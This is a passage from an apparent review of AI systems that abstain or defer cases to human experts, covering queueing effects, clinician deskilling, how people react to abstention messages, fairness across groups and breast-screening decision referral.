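If radiologists can read 220 images in an eight-hour day and the system hands over 200, patients wait an average of 24 minutes. If it hands over 218, they wait an average of four hours, so a 9% increase in work makes the wait ten times as long. If more than 220 images keep arriving each day, the queue grows without limit.

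The same thing can happen on an online platform that moderates most posts automatically and sends the uncertain ones to people. While a post waits, either a hateful message stays up or a harmless one stays hidden. A big news event could increase both the number of posts and the share that are unfamiliar, and both would lengthen the queue. Chow's rule with a fixed penalty for abstaining does not include the delay that each new case causes for those behind it. To account for this delay, the penalty would have to rise with the length of the queue. The system would then decide some posts alone that it would have handed over on a quiet day.

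Some deferral rules include workload limits. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, proposes a router for glaucoma screening that first estimates whether a case needs a person and then chooses among the experts available for it. Training penalises the router if it hands over more than a set share of cases on average, so a backlog can still build up on a particular day. Training also penalises relying too heavily on a few experts, but it doesn't force an equal split, because some experts are better than others.

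In Zhan's design, the system decides a case itself when no expert is available. This avoids delays, but the same doubtful image could go to an ophthalmologist at noon and get an automatic answer at midnight. Waiting until morning might be safer in glaucoma, which usually progresses slowly, but not in acute respiratory failure. Zhan's tests don't show how the rule would work with a real rota, because an expert was counted as available if the dataset contained that expert's decision on the image.

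Outside normal hours, a hospital may also have doctors on duty but not the right specialist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance* suggests that optional advice could be especially useful at these times. For cases handed over at night, the break-even condition has to use the error rate of the doctor on duty. A study in which specialists read the handed-over images may be a poor guide to how well a junior doctor covering several wards would read them.

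### Fatigue and loss of skill

Counting cases can exaggerate how much work deferral saves. Suppose 800 easy images take half a minute each and 200 hard ones take three minutes each. Reading all of them takes 1,000 minutes and reading only the hard ones takes 600, so deferral spares experts 80% of the images but only 40% of the work. CoDoC's savings are measured in readings, and Farzaneh and colleagues measured the share of X-rays that physicians would have to review, so neither figure shows how many hours a hospital would save.

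The remaining hours may also be more tiring. Radiologists already become less accurate over an ordinary morning, as Mou and colleagues noted, and a day of hard images gives them no easy ones in between. But they would also have fewer images to read and could spend longer on each. Tests on archived cases can't show which effect is larger, because the readers in those tests saw the usual mix of easy and hard images. A hospital could find out by adding some easy images to the handed-over ones on randomly chosen days and comparing accuracy on the hard images between those days and the others.

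People may also lose skill if they come to rely on a machine. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. After the tool arrived, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool's introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Zhou (2025) reviews the study's methods in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

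A loss of skill may not explain the fall. Patients in the two periods differed, and Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

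A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
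|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. When the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination, their results after the AI was removed were almost the same as before it was introduced. But some of them performed few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

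The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

The Polish result is most relevant to systems that sometimes withhold advice from doctors who are used to having it. The match is imperfect because the study chose which patients to examine without AI by date, while an abstaining system would leave doctors without help on the harder cases. Neither study tested automatic routing, which might affect skill differently. A radiologist who receives only uncertain images keeps practising on hard cases but sees few clearly normal ones, which trainees may need to learn what normal looks like.

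Fatigue or lost practice could raise the human error rate after a hospital introduces a system. If the hospital measured its doctors' accuracy only beforehand, it may use too low a value for h in the break-even condition.

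## How people change their decisions when told the system has abstained

Telling a person that the system has abstained can also change their error rate. The third premise of the safety argument is that the message does not increase it. This assumption is built into simulations, and only a few experiments have shown people the message and recorded what they did next.

Systems withhold advice to avoid automation bias. Noti and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants released before trial would break the terms of their release. Participants made a prediction, saw an algorithm's prediction and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first prediction was more accurate than the algorithm's, and seeing the algorithm's prediction made 32% of those predictions worse. Withholding it would have prevented this, as long as its absence did no harm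 of its own.

### Clinicians treating acute respiratory failure

Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. They wrote up 45 cases from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, clinicians decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A model scored each patient from 0 to 100 for each condition, making 135 predictions.

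The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose 28 predictions to withhold. About one in ten of these was correct, because a real system would also withhold some correct ones. This let the researchers study how clinicians react to abstention separately from how well a system chooses when to abstain. A real system would choose less accurately and show clinicians more of its wrong predictions.

Each clinician decided three cases without the model and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw every score, and 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the withheld scores. The table covers only treatment decisions for the 28 selected predictions. It gives missed treatments as a share of patients with the condition and unneeded treatments as a share of patients without it.

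| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Unneeded treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong advice shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Advice withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Each clinician made several of these decisions, and many clinicians judged the same patient, so the decisions are not independent. The researchers therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average effect of each arrangement while accounting for how accurate each clinician is and how hard each patient is to diagnose. Without this adjustment, if a few hard-to-diagnose patients appeared more often in one arrangement by chance, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

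Clinicians alone were 62% accurate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly, to 50%. When the model abstained, accuracy was 55%, which was not significantly different from clinicians alone. Missed treatments rose significantly in both groups that used the model. The researchers compared each arrangement only with clinicians alone, so they did not test whether the difference between 50% and 55% was significant.

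Withholding the advice brought unneeded treatments back to normal but did not reduce missed ones. Nearly all of the 28 predictions were wrong, so when a patient had the condition, the withheld score almost always indicated "unlikely". Clinicians missed 41% of needed treatments when shown the score and 42% when shown the deferral message instead, so for these patients the message did about as much harm as the wrong advice.

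The evidence for extra missed diagnoses is weaker than the table suggests. Diagnostic accuracy, the study's prespecified main outcome, was 63% for clinicians alone, 53% with wrong advice and 62% with advice withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when advice was withheld, but the increase was not statistically significant. Clinicians also always did the cases without the model first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference from that baseline.

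Everyone who used the model saw the other 107 predictions, which were 91% accurate. On those conditions, clinicians made correct treatment decisions 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw all the advice and 83% when the model sometimes abstained. Weighted by the number of predictions in each set, overall accuracy was roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. Clinicians were therefore most accurate overall when the model sometimes abstained, as in the invented hospital, even though they were less accurate on the withheld conditions than clinicians working alone. Missed treatments on the 107 were slightly lower with a model that sometimes abstained, at 11% compared with 15% for clinicians alone. Whether clinicians missed more treatments in total depends on how many of the patients' real conditions were among the 28 withheld predictions.

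### Why clinicians may have missed more treatments

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition. They may also have shown availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees high scores for heart failure and COPD may give less thought to pneumonia, which has no score.

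Both explanations imply that clinicians become less inclined to diagnose the condition the system abstained on, whether or not the patient has it. The diagnosis results fit this, since missed diagnoses rose while false alarms fell from 28% to 21%. The treatment results fit less well, because unneeded treatments remained as common as before.

The effect seemed to depend on experience. When advice was withheld, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Experienced users may better understand what such a tool can and can't do, but they were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Training as a physician probably doesn't explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 percentage points) as among nurse practitioners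 and physician assistants (10 points). The study was too small to test differences between subgroups. Clinicians were also asked only whether they had used "a clinical decision support tool", which may not have used AI or been able to abstain.

Written cases have limits too. Clinicians completed the survey online in about 20 minutes and could not re-examine the patient later. On a ward they would feel more pressure to be right, which could make them rely on the model more or less. They also saw only six cases, which gave them little chance to learn what the model's abstentions meant.

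### Wildlife photographs

In another experiment, telling people that the model had abstained improved their decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs that a model had handed over, chosen so that the model's own prediction was right on half. The last two figures in the table are derived from averages in the paper.

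| What participants saw with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% |
| A notice that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Showing people the prediction alone lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on photographs the model got wrong, and raised it by only 5.1 points on those it got right. Bondi and colleagues attribute this difference to people and the model finding the same photographs hard. Without seeing any prediction, people already agreed with the model on 70% of judgements where it was right but only 45% where it was wrong, which left more answers that a wrong prediction could change. People also followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer, which is likely to be common on handed-over cases.

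Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral notice helped because people took it as a sign that the photograph was hard and concentrated. Two wildlife experts who took the photograph survey also did better with the notice, but Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern with other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. The clinicians in Jabbour's study also rated cases as slightly harder when the model abstained, but they decided them no better than when working alone.

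Their comparison also differs from the one needed to support the third premise. Participants knew that a model was involved and that it sometimes deferred, and they saw photographs without a message mixed in with the rest. Someone who had seen "AI model deferred" could take the lack of a message on the next photograph as a sign that it was easy. The 58.4% may therefore be lower than the same people would have scored with no system.

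### Withholding one answer or all of them

Jabbour and colleagues argue that findings from tasks with a single answer do not carry over directly to tools that withhold some answers and show others. The photograph task had only one question, so no other score could draw attention away from it. This might explain why the message helped people judging photographs but led to misses among clinicians. However, the studies differed in many other ways, including that the clinicians read detailed records while members of the public looked at pictures. Misses could also have increased in the photograph study, as they did among clinicians, even though accuracy improved.

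An experiment could show whether clinicians miss pneumonia because of availability bias or because they read "defers to you" as "probably not there". Both groups of clinicians would see the same message, but one would have only the pneumonia score hidden and the other would have all three scores hidden. If availability bias causes the misses, the second group should miss fewer cases of pneumonia, because no other condition has a score to draw their attention. If clinicians are misreading the message, both groups should miss about the same number.

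In automatic routing, the person usually doesn't see the system's answer on a handed-over case. Bondi's study is closer to that arrangement. But a radiologist who receives only handed-over images would know that all of them were uncertain, and might soon stop taking extra care in response to the notice.

### How abstaining affects the advice that remains

Abstention can also change how people use advice on other cases. Wolczynski and colleagues recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest a retirement account. For each one, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer. For 242 participants, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the third to sixth decisions, chosen at random. The other 213 always got advice. Both groups got sound advice on the last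 two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who rated their own expertise higher reacted significantly differently from those who rated it lower, although the fall in the lower-rated group was not significant by itself. Reactions depended on how expert people believed they were, as their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not predict how they reacted.

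Among self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Those who always got advice accepted it in 57% of these cases early on and 41% later, while acceptance rose from 61% to 67% among those whose AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But in the researchers' analysis, the lower burden increased acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

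The group that always got advice also saw more advice that conflicted with their own choices. On two decisions, the AI recommended a good option to people who might already have chosen a different good one. This could have irritated them and made them less receptive to later advice. The researchers found no sign of this among the self-rated experts, but the group included only 55 of them.

Because all the advice was sound, withholding it immediately lowered accuracy. On the third to sixth decisions, 83% of final answers were correct in the abstention group, compared with 91% in the other group. On the last two, self-rated experts did better after abstentions (87% against 78%) and everyone else did worse (85% against 90%). Over all six decisions, abstention raised the self-rated experts' accuracy by about one point and lowered everyone else's by nearly eight. A real system should reduce accuracy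 less than this, because it would be designed to withhold its worst advice.

Greater acceptance of advice helps only when the advice is right. Noti and Chen ran an experiment in which 1,096 online participants made predictions about defendants. Some participants received an algorithm's advice at random times, and the less often they got it, the more closely they followed it, which the researchers call a "scarcity effect". On average, they moved 77% of the way from their own prediction to the algorithm's, compared with 32% for people who always saw advice. Following the advice more closely did not make their predictions more accurate.

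An abstaining system could reduce automation bias in cases where it abstains and increase it in the rest. A doctor who believes that the system gives advice only when that advice is very likely to be right might follow wrong advice that she would otherwise have questioned. None of these experiments tested this directly. The advice that remained visible in Jabbour's study was mostly right, and in Wolczynski's study it was always right.

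### What users think of an abstaining system

Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, found no sign that users think less of a system that abstains. In their study, 108 people sorted short phrases by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. All participants got correct suggestions on clear phrases. On ambiguous phrases, a third of the participants got correct suggestions, a third got none and a third got wrong ones.

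| Suggestions on ambiguous phrases | Users' accuracy | Trustworthiness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76% | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.88 |

Ratings of the system's performance and competence did not differ significantly either. But users trusted the system that misled them as much as the one that helped, so their ratings are weak evidence of whether a system is safe. Many were also unaware of the suggestions' influence. Of those who got wrong suggestions, 56% said the suggestions had not affected their decisions. The study had no group working without a system, so it can't show whether people labelled the withheld phrases as well as they would have alone.

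In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023, *Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew it had done so. The researchers attribute this to greater self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. This is encouraging for automatic routing, though it doesn't address the partial advice that Jabbour's clinicians received.

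### Messages, training and interfaces

A clearer message is the easiest remedy to try, but it may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's abstention group missed more treatments even after ticking a box to confirm that they understood the message. All of them had to tick it, so nobody knows whether they would have missed more without it. A hospital could also display a reminder, such as "Pneumonia has not been ruled out", where the score would have appeared. None of these experiments compared different wordings, but Bondi's results suggest leaving out the doubtful prediction, since adding it to the deferral notice lowered accuracy by about three points.

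The stated reason for abstaining could matter as much as the wording. Papenmeier's team told participants that the software could not reach a decision. Wolczynski's team told theirs that the AI gave advice only when it would be highly valuable, so a person who had just chosen an option could take "No advice available" as mild approval of that choice. Wolczynski's team tested their instructions for clarity on 360 people beforehand, but did not compare the effects of different reasons.

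Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training. This is plausible because the effect was smaller among experienced clinicians, but nobody in their study received such training. Practice cases could help if clinicians learned the true diagnosis after each one and found that the condition was often present even when the system had abstained.

The system could also hide every score for a patient whenever the model withholds one. In Jabbour's study, this would have affected 23 patients and hidden 41 other predictions, most of them right. If clinicians then returned to their unaided accuracy on all of these conditions, they would make about two more correct decisions on the 28 withheld predictions (a gain of 7 percentage points) and about three fewer on the other 41 (a loss of about 7 points). Hiding the extra scores could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough missed treatments.

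A system could also supply evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this in experiments where people checked whether sentences written by an AI were true. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and selected evidence. The equivalent for a chest X-ray is harder to design, because highlighting part of the lung already suggests that something is wrong there.

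Noti and Chen tested a system that waits for the person's answer before deciding whether to give advice. If it gives none, the first answer stands, so the abstention can't affect it. Predictions were more accurate than with constant advice (0.622 against 0.578, where 1 is perfect). Both groups answered before seeing any advice, and giving advice at random times brought no such gain, so the benefit came from choosing when to advise. But the types of error changed here too. The share of harmless defendants wrongly rated high-risk fell from 38% with constant advice to 23%, while the share of actual violators rated low-risk rose from 42% to 51%. A hospital that adopted this design would still need to count missed treatments separately, and its doctors would have to enter a provisional diagnosis for every patient before seeing any advice.

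## Who is handed over, and whether it is fair

The fourth premise of the safety argument is that deferral divides cases fairly between the machine and human experts. This premise can fail if the system hands over one group's cases far more often than another's, or if it is confidently wrong about one group and keeps cases it should have handed over.

### Why uncertainty gathers in some groups

A model tends to be less certain about people when its training data contained few others like them, or when their records are incomplete. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lending. Past discrimination has left some groups with limited or incomplete credit histories, so a model has less information for predicting whether they will repay a loan.

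Using the same threshold for everyone creates two tracks. Under automatic routing, the machine decides most cases from the majority and hands a larger share of minority cases to a human. Under withheld advice, a person decides every case but gets the machine's help less often when the case comes from the minority. Which track is better for a group depends on how accurate the machine and the people are for that group.

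*Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that its model flagged 35.7% of patients from primary care and rural facilities as highly uncertain, against 13.1% of patients from specialist hospitals. The paper attributes the gap to differences in resources and presents the extra flags as fair treatment. But the model was slightly more accurate for the primary care and rural patients (85.5% against 82.6%). If abstention is meant to catch errors, it is hard to justify flagging these patients nearly three times as often.

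*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that track what pupils know, with a target coverage of 80%. Abstention differed little by gender, at 19% to 22% of cases for female pupils, male pupils and those of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't count this as unfair, because it found that no group's cases were handed over more often than their difficulty would explain.

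### When the average improves and the minority does worse

Equal abstention rates don't guarantee fairness either. Suppose a system receives 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority.

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors if the system decides every case | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |
| Cases handed over | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the system would have made on those | 70 | 2 | 72 |
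| Errors on the cases it keeps | 20 of 720 (2.8%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |

When the system hands over exactly a fifth of each group, selective risk (the error rate among the cases it decides) falls from 12% to 6% overall but rises from 30% to 35% for the minority. The system makes most of its minority errors with high confidence, so the minority cases it hands over are mostly ones it would have got right.

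The human experts may not make up for this. Deferral reduces errors for the majority if the experts err on less than 39% of the handed-over cases, but for the minority only if they err on less than 10%. If they err on 20% in both groups, total errors fall from 90 to 56 for the majority and rise from 30 to 32 for the minority.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that real models can behave like this. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which a model can learn a misleading shortcut. In the X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need the diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

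As coverage fell, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but results for the worst-off group varied. When the task was to judge hair colour from celebrity photographs, with gender as the shortcut, the worst group's accuracy fell. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell to 50%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

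To explain this, Jones and colleagues gave each case a margin, which is the system's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the system gives right answers on cases with margins above τ and wrong answers on those below −τ. If F(τ) is the share of margins no higher than τ, accuracy on the cases it keeps is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

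For many symmetric distributions of margins, including the bell curve, raising the threshold provably increases a group's accuracy steadily if that accuracy starts above 50%, and steadily lowers it if it starts below. Suppose each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lifts accuracy from 84% to 96% for a group with an average margin of 1, but lowers it from 40% to 32% for a group with an average of −0.25.

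This fits the hair-colour result, where the worst group started below 50%. The minority in the table starts at 70%, so it can decline only if its distribution is lopsided, with a long tail of confident errors. The worst group in the X-ray data also started above 50%, and its distribution was skewed the same way.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses which ones to keep without regard to group. The system in the table keeps 752 of its 880 right answers and 48 of its 120 wrong ones. If it kept those proportions in both groups, the minority's error rate would be about 17% instead of 35%. The real systems generally did worse for the worst group than the hypothetical ones did.

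The benchmark would hand over 28% of minority cases and 19% of majority cases, because errors are more common in minority cases. Even a system that detects errors equally well in both groups will therefore send a larger share of minority cases to human experts.

### Rare conditions and shared thresholds

Recent clinical models have a similar problem with rare conditions. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. One model that combined health records with chest X-rays scored 0.739 for ranking patients who had a condition above those who did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Abstaining is supposed to improve results, but when the model could abstain, its average score across thresholds was lower, at 0.705.

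The model looked well calibrated overall, with an average gap of 2 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but the gap was 49 points among patients who had the condition in question. Abstention worked worst for the conditions where this gap was largest.

Part of the 49 points is unavoidable. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and a model gives every patient a probability of 10%. The model is perfectly calibrated, but among patients who have the condition, the gap between prediction and outcome is 90 points. The 49-point gap therefore doesn't prove that the probabilities were wrong, but it does show why a confidence threshold gives patients with the condition little protection. The model often gives them a high probability of being healthy, so their cases aren't handed to an expert.

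Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised this model's score with abstention to 0.764. But across the three designs that combined records and X-rays, the gains were small on average, varied by condition and were rarely statistically significant.

A shared threshold can also affect demographic groups differently. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 chest X-ray models, each with one cut-off for reporting a finding. False-alarm rates differed significantly by race in all 117. In the median model, the group with the most false alarms had 21 more per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the fewest. The models' ability to rank patients differed significantly by race in only 40 models. The study didn't test abstention, but with a shared confidence threshold, the share of cases handed to experts could vary just as much between groups.

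### The two-track objection and discrimination law

Sargeant and colleagues argue that the two tracks can be unlawful in the United Kingdom. They consider withheld advice in two imagined settings, a lender deciding on loans and a judge sentencing offenders. Two loan applicants may be equally creditworthy, but the model's prediction for one of them is uncertain because its training data included few people from her group. A loan officer decides her application without seeing the prediction. She waits longer, and her result depends more on which officer she gets. The officer also loses whatever information the uncertain prediction contained.

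The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, the Act allows no justification for it. Sargeant and colleagues think using a confidence threshold probably isn't direct discrimination, because uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership, but they regard the question as open.

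Indirect discrimination is the more likely claim. It occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. In their view, the threshold is such a rule, and a slower and less consistent process is such a disadvantage. A lender could reply that abstention prevents wrongful refusals, but it would then need evidence that loan officers make fewer errors on these applications, which is also the second premise of the safety argument. It would also have to explain why a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the model or setting thresholds by group, would not work.

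Public bodies have a further duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In a case brought by Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues infer that a public body should ask a supplier about calibration within each group before buying a system.

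They prefer an alternative called selective friction, in which the decision-maker always sees the prediction, with a yellow warning flag if it is uncertain. Everyone then goes through the same process and no information is lost. They worry most that a lender or judge will override a flagged favourable prediction and refuse the loan or impose a harsher sentence. If this happens more often to members of one group, the flag harms those it was supposed to protect. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides of algorithms were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged.

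Human review is not obviously a disadvantage. The law sometimes gives people a right to it, it is the normal procedure in sentencing, and an applicant whom the machine would wrongly refuse may prefer a loan officer. The argument also relies on disparities in the two settings that were inferred from other research, not measured in a working system.

The experiment with wildlife photographs is also evidence against friction, because people who saw the deferral notice did worse when they also saw the model's prediction. Sargeant and colleagues accept that friction may not improve decisions and claim only that it is easier to defend legally.

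Group thresholds may also be a legally riskier alternative than their proponents suggest. If being sent to a human is a disadvantage, as the proponents' argument requires, then a lender that applies a stricter threshold to applicants because of their race might be committing direct discrimination, which it could not defend as justified.

Their analysis assumes that the uncertainty is real. An operator could falsely claim uncertainty as a pretext for turning people away or delaying them, and researchers have proposed audit methods to detect this.

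### When deferral makes decisions fairer

Deferral can also reduce unfairness if people judge the affected group better than the machine does. In the table, the system gets 30 of the 100 minority cases wrong. If it handed over all 100 and people got 15 wrong, the minority's error rate would halve. People would then decide every minority case, and most members of the minority would probably prefer that to a machine that is wrong twice as often.

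*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), which introduced learning to defer, tested the method with simulated decision-makers. In one test, which predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the researchers made the simulated judge unreliable on younger defendants by reversing 30% of its predictions about them. The system learned to hand over fewer cases involving younger defendants and more involving older ones. The most accurate deferring systems also had the highest accuracy for the worst-off of four subgroups, defined by race and age.

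However, the simulated judge was a second model whose inputs included whether each defendant later reoffended violently, which no real judge could know at the time. The result shows that a system can adapt to a known pattern of human error, but not that real judges are fairer on the cases it would send them.

Abstaining when confidence is low doesn't seem to produce the same benefit. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a comparison of many methods, abstention reduced errors but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained had the best results on five of six fairness measures.

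The mix of cases that people receive can also change how well they judge them. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed how lopsided this mix can be. In a chest X-ray task, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three deferral methods, set to hand over about 10% of all cases, handed over 38% to 48% of the cases in that class.

The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When half the pictures were smooth, people classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly. When nine in ten were smooth, they got 62% of them right. Similarly, when most pictures were not smooth, people got fewer of the not-smooth ones right. One explanation is that people expect a mixture of answers, so after a long run of the same answer they start to doubt themselves and switch wrongly.

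In the lopsided sets, people's switches were less accurate after longer runs. Radiologists may be less affected, because they have expertise and sometimes learn the true diagnosis, while the participants got no feedback. But if radiologists do react this way, the group whose cases the system hands over most often would get less accurate human decisions. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases they receive may be unevenly mixed.

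### Building fairness into the rule

Developers can put limits on how a system treats each group. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let the operator choose the coverage for every group and also require equal shares of positive answers, such as loan approvals. Their method will

minimise R subject to φₛ = αₛ and qₛ = q for every group s

where R is selective risk, φₛ is coverage in group s, αₛ is the coverage the operator chose for that group, qₛ is the share of positive answers among the group's decided cases, and q is that share among all decided cases. The solution uses different cut-offs for each group. Developers can add it to a finished model using cases without known answers.

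The operator must know each person's group at the time of the decision, which may be unlawful or impossible. Achieving both fairness and accuracy also requires people to decide more cases, and Schreuder and Chzhen warn that they assume people will decide those accurately and fairly. Their constraints also don't cover errors. The system in the table already has 80% coverage in both groups, and it could approve equal shares of each while being wrong about 35% of the minority.

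Another approach is to require that every group's error falls as coverage falls. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) proves that this will happen, for models that predict a number, under the condition

Y ⊥ D | Φ(X)

Here Y is the true outcome, D is the person's group and Φ(X) is the information the model extracts from the case. The condition is that once we have this information, knowing the group doesn't help predict the outcome. The proof also assumes that the model's prediction and uncertainty are the outcome's true average and variance given that information. Unlike the system in the table, a system that met both conditions could not make the minority worse off, but the gap between the groups could still widen if the majority's error fell faster.

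Jones and colleagues addressed the problem during training, by minimising the loss of whichever group was doing worst rather than the average loss. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy improved consistently as the models abstained on more cases. This method needs group labels for the training cases but not for the people the system later assesses.

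Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, also use group labels only in training. They train a separate predictor for each group, then another model that chooses among the predictors, a clinician or a combination. On four sets of medical images, their method performed better than the others they tried, both overall and after a penalty for gaps between groups. But they simulated the clinicians, with an accuracy of 92% to 98% and random errors. Real clinicians may be less accurate for some groups, so the test does not show whether the method would be fair in a hospital.

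Small groups are difficult for all of these methods because developers have few cases to estimate their error rates from. In the earlier example of a certified cut-off, a 5% target required 149 error-free answers. To certify a cut-off separately for a minority that makes up a tenth of patients, a hospital would need about 1,500 labelled cases overall, and more if the system made any errors or abstained on some of them. If the hospital can't certify a cut-off for that group, the cautious rule is to hand over all of the group's cases, which recreates the two tracks.

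*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) uses evidence from the broader groups that members of a small group belong to, so that fewer of them are sent to a human just because data about them are scarce. It abstains only when the evidence rules out every definite prediction. But the predictions these people get instead could be wrong if the small group differs from the broader one in a way the data are too sparse to reveal.

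## Health: breast screening, chest X-rays and eye screening

Much of the field evidence on deferral comes from breast screening, where radiologists are scarce and most of the images they read are normal. One German system was simulated on old mammograms and later entered routine use, so we can compare its developers' predictions with what radiologists did.

### A simulation on old mammograms

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes "decision referral", in which an AI system gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious they look. The system classifies an exam as normal if the score is below a lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above an upper one. Exams in between go to a radiologist. The researchers set the thresholds so that, in the images used for tuning, 97% of cancers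 scored above the lower one and 98% of healthy exams scored below the upper one.

They then ran the system on 82,851 exams from two sites that had supplied none of its training images, and combined its answers with the radiologists' original decisions.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| System alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral (simulated) | 89.8% | 94.3% |

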